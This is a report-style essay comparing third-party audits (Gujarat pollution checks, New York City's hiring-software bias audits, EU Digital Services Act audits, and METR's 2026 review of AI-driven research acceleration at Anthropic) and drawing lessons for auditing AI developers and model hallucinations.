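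Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave plants slightly above the limit little reason to do so.

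The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but all the plants in the reformed system received this change at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

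#### Applying the reform to AI developers

AI auditors will face the same conflict of interest if they depend on the developer for next year's contract. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat one in five checks. Some checks are easy to repeat, such as whether a developer ran a test it had promised, or how often the same version of a model gets the same medical questions wrong.

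Many other model risks have no agreed method of measurement. Two chemists who sample the same wastewater should get similar results, but two honest experts can give very different estimates of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. An accuracy bonus would work badly for these risks, because the auditor could earn it by guessing what the second expert would say. Random assignment and central payment avoid this problem because they remove the pressure to please the client even when nobody knows the right answer.

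Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while a regulator of AI developers might have only two or three to choose from. Learning how a developer works takes longer than sampling wastewater, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex fields such as financial auditing. Longer assignments would also prevent a developer from dismissing a critical auditor after its first report.

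### New York City's audits of hiring software

Gujarat's regulator had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit, but the researchers could compile one from facts such as each plant's products and wastewater discharge. In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Nobody could easily compile a list of the employers that needed an audit under this law. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

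The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it would let the employer publish the 0.7 and keep using the software.

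For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

An employer without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Suppose two shops use the same program to score applicants. The first needs an audit because it gives the score more weight than anything else, while the second needs none because it weighs the score equally with an interview and never lets the score overrule its managers. A job seeker cannot tell which shop is which. An employer without a published audit might also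 use no such software, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result.

Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may treat groups fairly, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. The penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit based on a bad audit could cost far more. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the software used by employers who didn't publish one.

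#### The Comptroller's review

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants often could not know that software had screened them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the review, which was published in December 2025. The Comptroller also criticized the handling of complaints and found the city's compliance reviews inaccurate.

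The Comptroller's staff also examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. They identified 17 possible breaches, compared with the one the city had found, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. These were only potential breaches, but the large difference suggests the city had missed many problems. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised to improve enforcement.

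#### Who needs an audit

Illinois avoids part of New York's problem because it defines large frontier developers by computing power and revenue. A developer cannot escape the audit by claiming that people give little weight to its model's answers. The state will also know from the disclosure statements which companies to ask for a report. An outsider still can't measure how much computing power a developer used, but a regulator can investigate a few large companies far more easily than thousands of employers.

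New York's experience is more relevant to audits of deployers. If a law required an audit of every chatbot that "substantially" influences medical decisions, each clinic could decide that its own chatbot did not. A better law would make every clinic that uses a chatbot in medical decisions enter it in a public register, with either an audit or a signed explanation of why it is exempt. A missing entry would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could check a sample of the explanations.

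Auditors would also have difficulty getting access to the systems they audit. Most employers rent their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors usually have direct access to its training data and inner workings. A clinic would have the same problem with a chatbot built on another company's model. The law would have to require the developer to help the auditor, which New York could not easily do because many software suppliers are outside the city.

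New York's auditors had a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules still left them to decide how to access the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors measuring hallucinations would also have to agree on what counts as an error and how serious it is.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. Some of the duties that auditors examine are specific, such as promptly telling users what the platform decided about a post they reported. Others are very broad, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to matters like public health, civic debate and fundamental rights.

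These broad duties make the EU audits the closest precedent for audits of foundation models. The EU audits also go further than the Illinois audit because the auditor has to judge whether a platform complies with the Digital Services Act itself, including whether its safeguards are reasonable and effective.

#### Who performs the audits and what they conclude

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, performed 17 of the first 19 Digital Services Act audits, published in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares those audits with 23 from the second round. Positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The remaining opinions were positive with comments. Auditors still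 gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion.

The higher share of positive opinions does not prove that platforms became safer. KPMG, which has a commercial interest in these audits, left out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion when it calculated the shares. The second round also added four services. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX should have been included too, but neither had published a report by December 2025.

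Auditors were most critical where the duty was specific. In the second round, auditors gave a negative opinion in 43% of reports on whether platforms promptly notified users of their decisions and explained how to challenge them. On systemic risk, auditors more often gave a positive opinion with comments. KPMG attributes this to the broad and subjective wording of the duties and says auditors need more guidance.

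#### Audits by the platform's own standard

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what each duty requires, but EY mostly copied the text of the act into its report on Facebook and added Facebook's own definitions. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY had agreed in its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation.

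The audits did make these definitions public, so regulators and researchers can challenge them. Illinois auditors will work from frameworks that are already public, so they would add even less than EY did if they deferred to the developer's reading of a vague promise.

Holznagel also found that auditors did little testing. On the duty to confirm receipt of users' reports, EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission" and seen the confirmation. It did not describe trying different devices, accounts or types of report. On systemic risk, auditors mainly checked whether the platform had followed a documented process. EY's audit of YouTube offered no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms that decide which videos people see. A similar exclusion in an audit of an AI developer would leave out the model.

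Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law for themselves will sometimes disagree, and thinks this is useful while the meaning of the duties is unsettled. The accounting firms' caution is also understandable. If an auditor declares a risk assessment adequate and the European Commission later fines the platform over it, the auditor's reputation suffers and its client may sue. A regulator could ease this concern by publishing detailed standards.

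#### How X replaced a critical auditor

The auditors are most cautious when the Commission is already investigating a platform. An industry group that includes the accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advises auditors in many such cases to give no opinion on the duties under investigation, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. EY therefore gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook. Holznagel finds no basis in the act for withholding conclusions in this way, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

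FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did give opinions on duties under investigation. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might disagree. X then hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation, and X received no negative opinion on any individual duty that year.

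X was allowed to change auditors, and its motive is not public. But BDO belonged to the industry group, so X could predict that BDO would withhold those opinions. Developers in Illinois will also be able to replace a critical auditor, unless the state adopts longer auditor assignments like those Duflo and colleagues suggest.

Withholding opinions would be especially harmful in AI audits. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If auditors gave no opinion on anything under investigation, their reports would omit the incidents that most need independent scrutiny. A legislature could state that an open investigation does not excuse auditors from giving an opinion, and protect them from lawsuits over reasonable opinions that a regulator later rejects.

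#### The 2026 reports

Platforms began publishing their third round of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that some were still missing on 1 December, so there are no complete totals yet. FTI found that the pornography site Pornhub was failing to protect minors, as it had the year before. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI did not accept this argument.

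FTI judged the substance of Pornhub's decision as well as its paperwork, which shows that auditors can do more than check a process. FTI had more guidance than auditors of most systemic risks have, because the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Most companies now compare their measures with these guidelines. But Pornhub was able to ignore the same criticism for two years, so the finding will protect children only if the Commission acts on it or Pornhub changes its decision.

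Platforms also paid more attention to generative AI in 2026. Google's assessments, for example, now cover people who discuss suicide with an AI or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not address whether the companies keep users safe.

These audits will soon cover a chatbot directly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must comply with the act's stricter rules by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). False medical answers that reach millions of people could count as a systemic risk to public health. The act sets no acceptable hallucination rate, so ChatGPT's auditor will have to decide whether to accept OpenAI's view of how many errors are tolerable.

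## METR's outside reviews of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to many of its internal research records, although no law required this. METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI helping with the research. It published two reports on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Neither dealt with false outputs, but the terms of access and publication would matter just as much in an audit of hallucinations.

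### Who METR is and how it got access

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers use to set charges.

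METR therefore avoids the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors, but it still needs developers to give it access. It has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

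METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, on narrower terms. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. For another review, published in October, METR's staff saw only the internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

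For the November reports, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews.

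METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

During the assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, but Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

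### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, summarizes its two conditions in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
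- AI's own contribution could plausibly explain the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it had risen since. The analysis included unreleased models, so METR could date models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. An outsider who tracks only public releases would miss progress that the company is already using.

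METR estimated that the score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to METR. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

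The benchmark scores alone are therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. Most of the team, relying partly on evidence METR could not publish, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could have exaggerated the increase, and many of the benchmarks are now too easy to measure further progress well.

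### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress had doubled, it would have been roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest of these.

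The interviews suggested how AI might help. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried far more. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for individual researchers might only double the pace of overall progress. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. Its pace then rises with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labor. Overall progress also depends on training compute, so it would speed up less than algorithmic progress.

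The more important challenge concerns computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubled research labor relative to its old trend and Anthropic also doubled research compute, progress would double. The extra labor alone would have multiplied progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI would account for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half once research compute is included.

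METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because a company can separately expand its computing power for experiments. One could argue that AI caused the expansion by making experiments more worthwhile, and the cause matters because Anthropic's threshold distinguishes AI's contribution from extra computing power. Outsiders cannot determine the cause, since Anthropic treats information about compute as commercially sensitive and redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate.

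### The dispute over the August report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

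METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

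Anthropic could defend the public wording because its central estimate, 1.97, was below the threshold of 2. But that gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. A reader of the public version would have learned that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, but not that the company thought it might have. METR could identify this omission only because it had both versions.

Anthropic changed its position in the documents it filed before its planned stock market listing. It first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out in *Derived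 from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress.

The new determination supports METR's view that the threshold was close, but does not prove that Anthropic had crossed it in July. The timing also does not show that METR's reports changed the company's mind, since Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

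### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

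| Subject | What METR had | What readers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores | Scores and dates for released and unreleased models | The estimates, their ranges and a chart |
| AI's share of the acceleration | Interviews and internal measures | The 80% estimate and some of the interview evidence, but not METR's main reasons |
| Bottlenecks that could slow progress | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Only general conclusions |
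| Division of compute between safety and capabilities | No finding, because Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | Nothing |

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If rapid progress is itself a danger, publishing methods that help other developers speed up could add to that danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much of the material would have helped a competitor. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

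*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the reports came out, explains why transparency matters for evaluators as well as developers. If evaluators publish only a conclusion, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company, and other developers cannot learn from the evidence. Because METR warns about its missing evidence, readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

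### How legal duties would change such a review

As an audit, METR's work was strongest where it compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. It also found an acceleration that is much harder to see in released models alone. The public could not have obtained this information otherwise. The 80% estimate is weaker because it is a subjective judgment about a cause and METR could not publish its main reasons for it.

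A legal right of access would have mattered most for METR's check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached any conclusion, so nobody outside the company knows whether the split is what Anthropic says it is. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have finished the check. On other subjects, compulsory access might yield less than METR obtained voluntarily, because a company that has to cooperate may do only what the law requires. A law could avoid this by setting a minimum level of access and leaving developers free to offer more.

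A duty to publish would help less if developers could decide what to remove, as Illinois's publication rule largely allows. The law could instead require that the full report go to a regulator with technical staff, who would decide whether each redaction was justified. Competitors would still not see the secrets, but the public would no longer have to rely on METR and Anthropic alone. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the reports but wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

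METR also has no power to make Anthropic act on its findings. After its review of the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so criticism can lead to corrections without a legal duty. A law could require developers to answer each finding by a deadline and correct misleading statements. A regulator would need the power to order those corrections. A duty merely to answer would achieve little, since X and Pornhub both responded to their audits by rejecting the auditors' recommendations.

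### What a review of hallucinations would need

A review of hallucinations would need different evidence from METR's. Interviews and training metrics can help explain why a model makes mistakes, but reviewers would have to check its answers to find out how often it makes them. They would need:

- a random sample of real conversations, with any documents or web pages the model used
- the model itself, so that they could repeat questions and compare the answers
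- every internal accuracy test, including unpublished ones, with the number of correct answers lost whenever the developer reduced errors
- complaints about false outputs, with dates and a record of what employees did about them
- figures on how often people use the model for medicine, law and other subjects where mistakes are costly

METR's staffing would be enough to check a useful sample of claims. Two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks put in about 1,100 hours. Students checked about 12 claims an hour for HalluHard, and at that rate the team could check roughly 13,000 if it did nothing else. If it found no severe errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 claim in 4,400 contained one.

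Privacy would be the main obstacle, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal problems. Software could remove names from the conversations before reviewers read them on the developer's premises, but removing them would make false statements about real people harder to check. Reviewers might have to ask some users for permission to read their conversations in full.

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would justify far fewer redactions in a review of hallucinations. Competitors would learn little about how to build a better model from an error rate or a list of unanswered complaints, though they might learn more from details of a training method that reduces errors. A developer would have another motive to hide the complaints, because they could help people like Starbuck prove that it knew about false statements and did nothing.
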